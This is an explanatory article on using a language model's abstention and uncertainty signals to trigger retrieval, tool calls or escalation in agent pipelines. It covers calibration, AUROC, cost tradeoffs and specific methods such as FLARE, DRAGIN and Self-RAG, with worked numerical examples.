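# Abstention as a trigger for retrieval, tool use and escalation in AI agent pipelines

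## What it means for "I don't know" to trigger a search, a tool call or a handover

A language model abstains when it withholds an answer or an action, for instance by saying "I don't know" or asking for clarification. Models usually produce a fluent answer whether or not their training supplied the facts. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), lists three reasons for a model to abstain: the question may be unanswerable as it stands, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values. A refusal to avoid harm is normally final, but more information can fill a gap in knowledge or clarify a question. Many language models now work inside systems that can obtain that information.

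### One question through a pipeline

Suppose a user asks who directed a little-known film from the 1960s. The model may be able to answer from its parametric knowledge, which is what it can draw from its trained weights (the numbers set during training) without outside help. That is usually enough for a famous film, but the training text may have contained an obscure director's name only once or never. If the model gives a wrong name, the answer will read as fluently as a correct one.

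The system needs to estimate whether the model's own answer would be right. An abstention signal is any output or internal measurement used for this estimate, such as the words "I don't know", a stated confidence of 40%, or disagreement among several answers to the same question. A trigger is the rule that turns the signal into a next step. If the signal gives no cause for doubt, the user gets the answer. Otherwise, the system might use retrieval, which means fetching documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers. The model might also make a tool call, which is a structured request to an outside program such as a film database. A search engine is also a tool, so retrieval often happens through a tool call. Or the system might escalate by passing the question to a stronger model or a person. If none of these options is available or worth the effort, the system abstains and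 the user gets no answer.

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions through tools and sees the result of each. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes on its tool calls and can permit, force or block an action. The model may therefore trigger a search by writing the request itself, or the harness may trigger one based on a confidence score, without a request from the model.

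A pipeline with several models can use a cascade or a router to choose which one answers. A cascade tries the cheapest model first and passes the question to the next one when the current model's signal indicates that its answer is unreliable. A router picks a model before any has answered, so it has to estimate the difficulty from the question alone.

### Thresholds, calibration and discrimination

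The simplest trigger is a threshold on the signal. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) uses two thresholds for each model in a cascade except the last. If they are set at 0.8 and 0.3, for example, the model's answer goes to the user when its confidence is above 0.8, the question moves to the next model when confidence is between 0.3 and 0.8, and the whole cascade abstains when confidence is below 0.3. The cascade can abstain this early because small and large models tend to fail on the same questions, so very low confidence from the small model is a reason to expect that the large one will also fail, at a higher price. The last model has only the lower threshold, since there is no later model to pass the question to.

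Moving a threshold changes how many questions the system hands over, but whether it hands over the right ones depends on the signal. Two properties of the signal, calibration and discrimination, are easy to confuse. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often answers are correct, so about 70% of answers given with 70% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones.

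Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right and four wrong, and reports 60% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect by the standard measure, expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. Here there is one group, and its gap is zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the general form of this case, a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy. The signal is useless as a trigger because every question has the same score, so any threshold hands over either all the questions or none. With a threshold of 50%, the system hands over none of the ten, and users receive four wrong answers. With a threshold of 70%, it hands over all ten, six of them needlessly.

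If the model reports 95% confidence on the six right answers and 85% on the four wrong ones, it is poorly calibrated, because its average confidence is 91% and its accuracy is only 60%. But a threshold of 90% still hands over exactly the four wrong answers.

Researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that, for a confidence score, this is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. (For a signal of doubt, the wrong answer should score higher, and the AUROC is the same.) Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The constant signal ties on all 24, and since a tie counts as half, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The overconfident signal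 orders all 24 correctly and scores 1.0. A signal that ordered 18 correctly and six wrongly would score 0.75.

Calibration still matters, because a designer who weighs the resources a search uses against the chance of an error needs answers given with 60% confidence to be right 60% of the time. But a trigger needs discrimination most, and real signals discriminate only moderately well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71, which it finds consistent with the average in the literature. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% with that signal, the model has to discard 52% of its correct answers, or 39 of the 75 it would get right out of 100 questions. By the same analysis, the loss becomes negligible only at an AUROC of about 0.95, far above that of any method reported so far for questions that depend on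 factual knowledge.

### Abstention as a final output and as an intermediate event

Those 39 answers are lost if abstention is the system's final output, because the user gets "I don't know" to a question the model would have answered correctly. If each abstention starts a search instead, a mistaken abstention does less harm. The search is unnecessary in those 39 cases, but the user can still receive the right answer unless the documents mislead the model. The system also withholds about 23 of the 25 answers that the model would have got wrong, and a search gives it a chance to answer those questions correctly. The other two or so pass the threshold and reach users as errors, which is the remaining 5%.

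Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, survey research that has moved from using uncertainty as a score for finished text to using it to control what the system does next. They also point out that most methods for agents decide whether to call a tool but don't address what to do when the tool's output is uncertain or wrong.

In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested abstention as an intermediate event in a working product, Shopify's assistant for online merchants. A coordinating model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) passes each request to a specialised sub-agent built on a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. One merchant asked for a segment of customers who had visited the store several times but never bought anything. The sub-agent for customer segments could not do this alone. In the original system it guessed, selecting everyone with zero orders and ignoring the condition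 about repeated visits, and the assistant presented the result as if it were what the merchant had wanted. After training on examples of abstention, the sub-agent returned a short structured message that the request belonged to a different sub-agent, and the coordinator sent it there without showing the merchant the abstention.

Across 4,000 test requests, the share of sub-agent outputs that passed the checks rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the abstention categories in the prompt, with no training, gave 70.5%. Part of the rise to 78.9% comes from the scoring, which counts a correct abstention as a pass whether or not the merchant is then served. Ratings of whole sessions are better evidence. Outside experts judged 2,000 requests from June 2026 and rated 84% of the new system's sessions successful, against 71.5% for the system then in use. The retraining also corrected faulty examples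 in the old training data, so abstention may not explain all of the improvement. But as one would expect if abstention helped, the gain came mainly from the segmentation sub-agent, for which about 24% of requests seemed to call for abstention. The analytics sub-agent, for which fewer than 2% did, produced correct queries about as often as before.

### The comparison that matters

A model that guesses can still benefit from search, because the harness can force a search on every question whether or not the model recognises what it does not know. Showing that a model that abstains and searches beats a model with no tools therefore proves little about abstention. A more informative comparison puts two models with similar knowledge in the same system with the same tools, where one flags what it does not know and the other answers anyway. It then measures whether the abstaining model ends with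 more right answers, fewer wrong ones or lower cost.

These outcomes can come apart. Passing every doubtful question to a person will probably reduce errors, and it will also cost a good deal. Zellinger and colleagues handle this by combining the outcomes into a single loss:

loss = P(wrong answer given) + λ_c × expected cost + λ_a × P(abstention)

The weights λ_c and λ_a express how much the user minds paying and how much the user minds getting no answer, each relative to getting a wrong answer. A hospital would presumably set both low and a film-trivia service would not, so the same two models could rank differently for each.

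Much of the research on abstention does not bear on this comparison because it tests only whether a model declines to answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) compares its benchmark for tool-using agents with thirteen others. Eleven of the thirteen give the model tools, but only four fully test whether it abstains in the middle of a task.

### From the reject option to retrieval on demand

The idea of a machine that declines to answer is much older than language models. C.-K. Chow analysed it in papers of 1957 and 1970, in connection with the automatic reading of scanned business documents. A character reader that cannot tell a smudged 3 from an 8 can reject the character instead of guessing. Chow's rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) restates, is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. The rule is optimal if those probabilities are correct.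 Chow assumed that they were fully known, but with a language model, getting a usable probability is most of the difficulty.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the subject much of its present vocabulary. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g), in which f predicts and g decides whether to accept the prediction. Its coverage is the share of cases that g accepts, and its risk is the average loss on those cases alone:

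coverage = E[g(X)], risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / coverage

Here X is a case, Y its true label and ℓ the loss from a wrong prediction. In the ten-question example, the overconfident signal with its threshold at 90% has a coverage of 0.6 and a risk of 0. With the constant signal, the system can only accept everything, at a risk of 0.4, or accept nothing. El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that, for some distributions of cases, a linear classifier can guarantee zero errors only by rejecting everything, even when a perfect rule exists and the data contain no noise.

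Coverage and risk don't measure what happens to a case after it is rejected. In practice, somebody often dealt with it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes deferral to a human expert as one purpose of rejection, so the older systems could already treat a rejection as a handover. But they generally lacked an automatic step that used few resources and could be tried first.

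*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) tested ten language models on about 14,000 factual questions, many on obscure subjects, with and without a retrieved paragraph from Wikipedia. The largest model was a version of GPT-3, several generations behind current models. It answered 24% of the questions correctly both with and without retrieval, and 49% wrongly both times. Retrieval turned a wrong answer right on 17% of the questions and a right answer wrong on 10%. In that last group, the retrieved paragraph seldom contained the answer.

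GPT-3 would have scored 34% by never searching, 41% by always searching, and 51% with a perfect trigger that searched only where it helped. Mallen and colleagues built an imperfect trigger, Adaptive Retrieval, which searched only when the Wikipedia page of the question's subject had fewer views than a threshold tuned for each type of question. The best version, which also let the model write background passages for itself, reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. Because the trigger relied on the subject's popularity and not on any doubt signalled by GPT-3, the experiment doesn't show how much a model's own recognition of its ignorance would add.

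## Working out when a handover is worth its cost

A search is wasted if the model would have been right without it, and also if the model is still wrong afterwards. Whether to hand over a question therefore depends on two probabilities: p, the chance that the model's own answer is right, and q, the chance that the answer is right with help. If a right answer is worth v and the help costs c, the system should hand over when

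(q − p) × v > c

Decision theorists call this value-of-information reasoning. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) applies it to a reviewer screening documents, who should take another look only while its expected value exceeds its cost.

*SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) provides figures for the rule. A DeepSeek model answered 400 questions, most of which required it to combine several facts. Allowing it to search raised its success rate from 69.4% to 73.6% and its average usage per question from 1,069 to 6,829 tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. In one of the paper's examples, a million tokens cost $1 and an extra right answer is worth 20 cents. At those prices, the 5,760 extra tokens cost 0.58 cents per question and the gain in accuracy is worth 0.84 cents, so searching is worth its cost on average. It would not be if an extra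 right answer were worth less than about 14 cents.

Wrong answers often do damage of their own. If each one costs w, a handover that turns a wrong answer right gains v and also avoids w, so the condition becomes (q − p) × (v + w) > c. The system can also abstain, which is worth zero on this scale. It then has three options:

- answer now: p × v − (1 − p) × w
- get help, then answer: q × v − (1 − q) × w − c
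- abstain: 0

For a question with p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, when v = w = 1 and c = 0.1, searching beats guessing because 0.2 × 2 is more than 0.1. But guessing is worth −0.4 and searching −0.1, so the system does best to abstain immediately, which is worth 0. If the model can tell after the search whether it has found the answer, it can answer in the half of cases where the search worked and abstain in the rest. Searching is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which makes it the best choice. Recognising ignorance is useful after a search as well as before it, though searching can damage that ability, as a later section explains.

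### Why doubt alone is the wrong target

Most triggers estimate only p, the model's chance of answering correctly without help. But a low p doesn't guarantee a large gain from a handover, because a question that is too hard for the model may also be too hard for the helper. The lowest p would mean the largest gain if help worked equally well on every question.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how often this happens to agents. They ran two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They replayed each run up to a chosen point and tried three continuations: the agent carried on, an expert took over, or the agent quit for a score of zero. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over to the expert was best in 46% of situations and quitting was best in 48%. The two kinds of situation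 were mixed together along the risk score, so no threshold could separate them. Recalibrating the score would not help, because it changes the values but not their order.

When the same predictor was trained on what the expert's takeover achieved, instead of on whether the agent would fail, its average shortfall from the best choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper, a controller trained on takeover outcomes handed over less often than a failure-based trigger (35% of tasks against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%). The advantage was small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the only help was the same model checking its answer and trying again.

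The gain from web search seems very hard to predict. Ning and colleagues ran 1,632 questions repeatedly with and without search to separate real gains from random variation between runs. The gain varied widely across questions, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Data from past runs improved their forecasts of success, but almost entirely by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. None of their predictors explained as much as 2% of the variation in gain, and increasing the training set from 20 questions to 1,100 hardly helped. Predicting the gain may also bring only a modest benefit. A selector given two trial runs of each option, at no charge, beat the best fixed policy by only 2.5 percentage points of success rate after token costs.

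*CoBRA* (2026) trains a router directly on the gain from using a tool, which it measures by running each training question with and without the tool and taking the difference in outcome. It puts questions that fail both ways into an ambiguous group, so the router does not learn to send them to the tool.

### A thousand questions

Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and guesses 10% of the other 400 correctly. If it never searches, it gets 640 right. Now add a trigger that flags 80% of the unknown questions and, by mistake, 10% of the known ones. It starts 320 + 60 = 380 searches. Suppose also that the model is right after a search on 85% of unknown questions and 95% of known ones. The total is then:

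- 540 known questions that the trigger leaves alone, all right
- 57 of the 60 known questions that it flags
- 272 of the 320 unknown questions that it flags
- 8 lucky guesses among the 80 unknown questions that it misses

That makes 877. Searching on every question gives 570 + 340 = 910.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 640 | 360 | 0 |
| Search on the trigger | 877 | 123 | 380 |
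| Always search | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Search on a perfect trigger | 940 | 60 | 400 |

So a guessing model can beat an abstaining one here if the harness makes it search every time, but the extra accuracy takes many more searches. Compared with never searching, the trigger uses 1.6 searches for each additional right answer. Going from the trigger to constant searching takes another 620 searches and yields 33 more right answers, or about 19 searches for each. Constant searching is justified only if an additional right answer is worth more than about 19 searches.

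The ranking also depends on how often searching turns a right answer wrong. The trigger and constant searching differ only on the 620 questions that the trigger leaves alone. On the 80 unknown ones, searching raises the number of right answers from 8 to 68, a gain of 60. The other 540 are known and already answered correctly, so searching can only make some of those answers wrong. If it does so for more than 60 of them, leaving accuracy on known questions below about 89%, the trigger is more accurate than constant searching and also uses fewer searches.

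Harm at that rate does occur. In *When Should Active RAG Retrieve?*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, five retrieved paragraphs per question. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that combine facts from different articles, retrieval turned a wrong answer into a right one on 31.9% of questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 4.0%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar benchmark, the figures were 15.9% and 8.8%. Without retrieval, the model answered only 15.4% of HotpotQA questions and 21.3% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly, so it lost about a quarter of its right answers on the first and two fifths on the second. The automatic scoring somewhat overstates this harm, since a manual check of 60 apparent cases confirmed 52. In most of those 52, the model botched a comparison or confused similar entities, and annotators usually blamed its use of the evidence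 rather than obviously bad retrieval.

Constant retrieval still did better on HotpotQA, scoring 43.4%, against 33.8% for the best trigger that retrieved on about half of the questions. When a model can answer few questions on its own, there are few right answers that unneeded retrieval could spoil, and each time the trigger skips a question the model can't answer, it misses a chance to correct the answer.

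### Four policies and the best case for each

Never searching is best when the model can already correctly answer nearly everything users ask, or when the search tool cannot supply the missing information. This policy adds no delay or search fees, and it avoids the risk that search results turn a right answer into a wrong one. Abstention is still useful without search, because "I don't know" can replace a wrong answer where errors have serious consequences.

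Searching on every query doesn't require an abstention signal, so it suits a model that guesses when it should abstain. It works best when the model knows little about the subject, a search is a small burden compared with an error, and the documents are reliable enough that retrieving them does little harm.

A trigger is worth using when a model gets a mix of questions it can and can't answer without search, and search uses a lot of resources or is often harmful. The trigger also needs a signal that separates the two kinds of question with little computation. How much computation this takes depends on when the system reads the signal. Qian and colleagues point out that a trigger based on the question alone needs almost none, while one based on the model's uncertainty about its own answer requires the model to generate that answer first. If the trigger then fires, the system also has to run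 the retrieval and generate a second answer.

The remaining policy is to let the model guess and then check its guess with a tool. This works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as when a program can run the model's code against tests. Suppose, in the worked example, that a perfect check confirms the 640 right answers and rejects the 360 wrong ones. If a search then corrects 85% of the rejected answers, the system ends with 946 right after 1,000 checks and 360 searches. That is six more than with the perfect trigger, because the check keeps the 40 lucky guesses. The trigger would have sent those to search, which would have got six of them wrong. For an obscure fact, though, checking the guess may take the same search as finding the answer, in which case guessing first only adds work.

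Checking a guess against a second guess needs no tool, but it uses tokens. Ning and colleagues had the model answer twice and search only if the answers differed. The answers agreed 65% of the time, and skipping those searches saved 3,451 tokens per question compared with always searching. The two guesses used 2,210 of those tokens, and the success rate fell by 1.9 points. Converting tokens to points at the rate given earlier, the policy ended 1.25 points worse than always searching. Their token count also includes a third answer when the first two agree. Reusing one of the first two would save about 700 more tokens, too few to close the gap.

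### What models do when the choice is theirs

In many agents, the model decides whether to call a tool. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested how well GPT-5.5 and six open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters make that decision. The tools were web search and a calculator, with three tasks for each. Every model did every task without the tool, with a required tool call, and with a free choice of whether to call it.

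The decision to call a tool can be divided into three parts: necessity, utility and affordability. Necessity is whether the model would fall short of an acceptable score without the tool. Utility is the score with the tool minus the score without it. It can't exceed the room for improvement, so there is nothing to gain when the unaided answer is already perfect. Affordability is whether the gain justifies the cost. With a budget of K calls, the best plan is to use them where the gains are largest.

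Need, usefulness and affordability each have a true version, computed from the outcomes, and a perceived one. Perceived need is the model's answer when asked whether it needs help. Perceived usefulness is inferred from its decision to call the tool, and perceived affordability from which calls it makes under a budget.

The table shows some of their results. The brackets give the share of questions on which the model called the tool. "Best in hindsight" calls the tool only where doing so raised the score.

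| Task and model | No tool | Always tool | Model decides | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing an entity (search), GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Describing an entity (search), Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Describing an entity (search), GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| Short factual questions (search), GPT-OSS-120B | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.76 (100%) | 0.79 (41%) |
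| Short factual questions (search), GPT-5.5 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
| Squaring long numbers (calculator), Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (99%) |
| Word problems with large numbers (calculator), Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.51 (5%) | 0.57 (5%) |

No single policy is best for every model and task. Requiring a calculator call is ideal for squaring numbers of up to 40 digits, but it badly hurts Mistral's performance on word problems. For GPT-OSS-120B on short factual questions, even a perfect trigger would improve results by only three points over searching every time, but it would use 59% fewer searches.

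GPT-5.5 is the most recent model in the set, and compulsory search made it worse on short factual questions. Since those answers score either 0 or 1, the table's figures imply that search changed 11% of the answers from wrong to right and 19% from right to wrong. That 19% is nearly three in ten of the questions GPT-5.5 answered correctly without search. This rate of harm would put the trigger well ahead in the worked example, but it is probably an overestimate. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at a setting that makes its answers vary from run to run, so some right answers would have turned wrong even without search, and the same variation inflates the hindsight column. They also capped its output at 512 tokens, which may have hurt its performance when it had search results to work through.

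Search can make a good answer worse. When asked to describe "Sky Blue" without search, GPT-OSS-120B wrote about the colour and got a perfect factuality score. With search, it retrieved pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. It then described the club instead, with errors, and scored 0.58. Across the 500 entities, search improved 44% of the descriptions that had room for improvement and worsened 32% of those that had already scored highly.

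The models varied in how well they judged their own need for the tool. GPT-OSS-120B called it mostly when it had reported needing help, but its calls were a poor match for the cases where the tool actually helped. Llama 3.2 3B searched for every entity, whether or not it had reported needing help. GPT-5.5 made some calls that didn't help and missed others that would have. Rewording the question about need also changed the replies noticeably, so "perceived need" depends partly on the prompt.

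Models also managed budgets badly. When the prompt stated how many calls remained, most models made fewer calls as the price rose but still overspent. None stayed within budget when they had to work out how many calls remained from the price and the number of calls already made. A designer who needs a hard limit should therefore enforce it in the harness.

Wu and colleagues then tried to replace the model's judgement with a reading of its hidden state, the list of numbers the network computes internally as it processes a question. They trained a small classifier on the final layer to predict true need. For entity descriptions, its AUROC ranged from 0.55 for Mistral, which was within error of chance, to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, report higher AUROCs on their own tasks, from 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. They used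 the reading to cut tool calls by 38%, with a 1.7% loss of accuracy.

The need classifier generally beat the models' own decisions, though the comparisons make it look better than it is. On entity descriptions, it raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.72 to 0.76, but it searched on 72% of them instead of 30%. Always searching also scores 0.76, so the classifier's benefit there was avoiding 28% of the searches. Under a 40% budget, it raised the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B's score from 0.74 to 0.78, but the rival policy kept the model's first calls until the budget ran out, which is a weak way to choose among them.

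A similar classifier for utility did worse, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.69 for entity descriptions. Need depends only on the model and the task, while utility also depends on what the tool will return and how well the model will use it. On word problems, for example, the need classifier found many that Mistral could not solve alone and directed it to the calculator, but Mistral used the calculator badly and its score fell from 0.51 to 0.43.

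### The accuracy that tool use itself can cost

A model may do worse with a tool even when the tool works perfectly, because calling it disrupts the model's reasoning. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call this loss a tool-use tax. They gave three models school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark, most of them reworded or with distracting text added. Each model solved the problems once by plain step-by-step reasoning and once as an agent with a calculator. All three were less accurate as agents, scoring 52.1% against 85.4% for Qwen3-4B, 75.8% against 91.4% for Qwen3-32B, and 76.6% against 90.7% for GPT-4.1-mini. The gap was wider on the original problems than on average (for GPT-4.1-mini, 75.4% against 93.2%), so distraction cannot be the main cause, although the paper presents the loss as a weakness under distraction.

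To find where the loss arises, they added the parts of tool use one at a time. The figures for Qwen3-4B are:

- plain reasoning: 85.4%
- the output format for tool calls, with no tool: 84.8%
- tool calls that return a useless placeholder: 30.6%
- tool calls that return real results: 52.1%

By the paper's estimate, the procedure of calling tools lowers the score by 54 points and the calculator's results recover 21. This split is uncertain, because a useless placeholder result could mislead the model in a way that ordinary tool use does not, but the net loss of 33 points does not depend on it. The calculator also contributed little that was new. For all three models, plain reasoning already solved about 90% or more of the problems that the model got wrong with placeholder results but right with real ones.

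The effect of tools on performance varies with the task. On HotpotQA, agents with tools for searching and reading text scored only 0.6 to 2.5 points below plain reasoning. *The Tool Illusion* (2026), a study of web agents built on five models, also reports a "hidden tax" from tools. But in tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.81 to 1.00 when it used a calculator to square long numbers, a task on which its unaided reasoning was less reliable.

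Attaching tools can lower accuracy even on questions where the model never calls one. With Qwen3-32B, the tool-call format alone cut accuracy from 91.4% to 78.6%. A designer who measures p on the plain model and then deploys it with tools attached may therefore overestimate how well it answers unaided. A harness that checks the abstention signal first and offers the tool only on flagged questions would avoid this loss on the rest.

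Attempts to fix the tool-use procedure itself have only partly worked. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues added a small classifier that decides whether an agent about to give its final answer must first take another step with the tool. Together with a prompt to review each calculation, the classifier raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on held-out arithmetic problems from 50.6% to 74.9%, closing about three quarters of the gap to plain reasoning. The best version closed 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini.

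## Choosing a signal that the model does not know

A builder can use several signals to estimate whether a model's own answer would be right: the confidence the model states, the probabilities it assigns to its words, the agreement among several of its answers, its hidden state, or a special marker it has been trained to write. These signals differ in cost and in the access they need. A company that rents a model over the internet may get only text, sometimes with probabilities. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can read the model's hidden state and retrain it.

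### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence requires only the model's text output. The prompt asks for a percentage or a phrase, either with the answer, which adds a few tokens, or afterwards, which adds one short call. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used the second method. They showed each of four models a question and its own answer, and asked it to rate the answer on a ten-grade scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". The grades separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' token probabilities did.

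Stated confidence often fails because the model gives much the same figure for everything, as in the ten-question example. The figure may also change with the wording of the prompt, as the replies about needing a tool did in the experiments by Wu and colleagues.

A variant called P(True) involves asking the model whether its proposed answer is true and measuring the probability that its next word is "True", so it requires access to the model's probabilities. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) tested it as a search trigger for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It triggered a search for every question in one dataset and for none in another, so a fixed policy for each dataset would have produced the same decisions.

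### Reading token probabilities

At each step, a model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The entropy at step t measures how widely it spreads them:

H_t = −Σ p_t(w) log p_t(w)

The sum runs over all possible tokens w. The entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 (with natural logarithms) when two tokens have half each. A system can score a whole answer by the mean or maximum entropy of its tokens. In "The film was directed by Jan Novak", the entropy may be high only at the name. The five easy words before it lower the mean but not the maximum, though a single odd choice of phrase can also raise the maximum. A method called SAR gives more weight to the tokens whose removal would most change the meaning of the sentence.

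Token entropy needs no extra model call, though the model has to draft an answer first. It measures uncertainty about words, so it can be high when the model knows a fact but could phrase it in several ways, and very low when the model repeats a common misconception it has learned.

Raw probabilities also tend to be overconfident. Kumaran and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They used a constant of 4.1, which fitted best on 1,000 separate questions. Because scaling keeps the answers in the same order, a builder who only wants to trigger a search for the most doubtful fifth of questions can skip it.

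### Comparing several answers

A system can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a method from 2023, first groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a smaller language model can judge. The method then computes the entropy over the groups:

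SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c, scaled so that the values for all groups add up to 1. If the system has access only to the text of the answers, it can use each group's share of the samples instead.

Suppose that five samples name the director of the 1960s film as follows:

- "Ilse Brandt"
- "The director was Ilse Brandt"
- "Ilse Brandt directed it"
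- "Karl Weiss"
- "Jan Novak"

The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.95. All five texts differ, so the entropy without grouping would be 1.61, the highest possible value for five samples. The semantic entropy would be 0.50 if four samples had named Brandt and 0 if all five had. A threshold of 0.7 would trigger a search in this example, but not if four samples agreed.

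This method takes five answers instead of one and up to 20 comparisons, since five answers make ten pairs and each pair needs a check in both directions. It fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, because five identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0. It also gives false alarms on questions with several right answers, such as a request to name any film by a given director.

Grouping sampled answers by meaning may be unnecessary when the answers are short. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested retrieval triggers on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. With semantic entropy as the trigger, their system searched on 83% of questions and answered 50.4% correctly. With lexical similarity, which compares the wording of the samples, it searched on 58% and answered 51.2% correctly.

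### Hidden states and trained markers

A probe is a classifier, like the one Wu and colleagues trained, that can predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer will be right. It requires access to the model's internals and a set of questions labelled by whether that model answered them correctly. It can make its prediction before the model has written anything, with less computation than generating one answer.

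Probe performance varies a great deal. The high AUROCs that Sun and colleagues reported were for predicting the need for a tool, which the next section covers. Kumaran and colleagues probed Gemma 3 27B just before it answered multiple-choice questions and reached an AUROC of only 0.59 for predicting correctness, about the same as the 0.62 from its token probabilities. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested three simpler measures of how far a hidden state lies from those seen in training. All three made the system search on every Natural Questions item but on at most 8% of TriviaQA items, so they barely distinguished between questions within either dataset.

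A trained marker is a special token that the model learns to write when it is unsure or needs help. Self-REF, for example, fine-tunes a model to write confidence tokens. The marker adds about one token to each answer, and the harness can read it as text. But the builder has to retrain the model, and the marker's accuracy depends on the training labels. If the labels reflect which questions another model could answer, or which ones this model could answer before an update, the marker will flag the wrong questions.

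### How retrieval methods turn signals into searches

Between 2023 and 2024, researchers built these signals into several methods that decide when to search. FLARE, from 2023, uses token probabilities and checks each sentence before keeping it:

1. The model drafts the next sentence.
2. If every token's probability is above a threshold, the sentence stays.
3. Otherwise, the system searches with the draft as its query, and can leave out the doubtful tokens so that a wrong name doesn't misdirect the search.
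4. The model rewrites the sentence with the documents in view and goes on to the next.

One weakness is that an improbable "the" can set off a search as easily as an improbable name. DRAGIN, from 2024, tries to prevent this by asking whether later text depends on the doubtful token. It uses attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. Each token's score is

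score = entropy × highest attention from any later token × s

where s is 0 for common function words and 1 for all others. When a score passes the threshold, the system cuts the text at that token, searches, and lets the model continue from there. It builds the query from the words that the model was attending to most at that point, which may come from anywhere in the question or the answer.

SeaKR, also first released in 2024, samples several continuations and measures how widely their hidden states scatter. If the scatter passes a threshold, SeaKR searches and keeps the retrieved passage that reduces the scatter most. It therefore needs both repeated sampling and access to the model's internals.

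Self-RAG trains a model to write markers called reflection tokens, one of which indicates whether to search. If the model writes the search marker, or gives it a high enough probability, the system fetches several passages and the model writes a continuation from each. Other markers grade whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports what the model wrote and how useful the answer is, and the system keeps the continuation with the best grades. The labels for the search marker originally came from GPT-4, which judged whether documents would help with a given request. The marker therefore reflects the kind of request more than any gap in the trained model's knowledge.

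Adaptive-RAG uses a separate classifier, built on the older language model T5-large, to read each question and choose between no search, one search and a series of searches. The classifier makes this choice without any signal from the answering model. Its training labels came from running all three options on each training question and recording the simplest one that gave a right answer. The labels therefore depend on what the answering model knows, and they can go out of date when a builder replaces that model.

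Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that FLARE, DRAGIN, Self-RAG and Adaptive-RAG all pause the model while a search runs, typically for 100 to 500 milliseconds with an outside source. Their system starts the search early. A small network reads the model's hidden states and attention and predicts a rise in entropy 8 to 16 tokens ahead, so the documents can arrive by the time the model needs them. They train the network on points where entropy was high and label a point as worth a search only if retrieval improved the final answer, which makes the training target closer to the benefit of searching than to uncertainty alone. They report 43.5% less total delay than with a system that waits for each search, with answer quality within 1%.

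### Thirty-five methods compared

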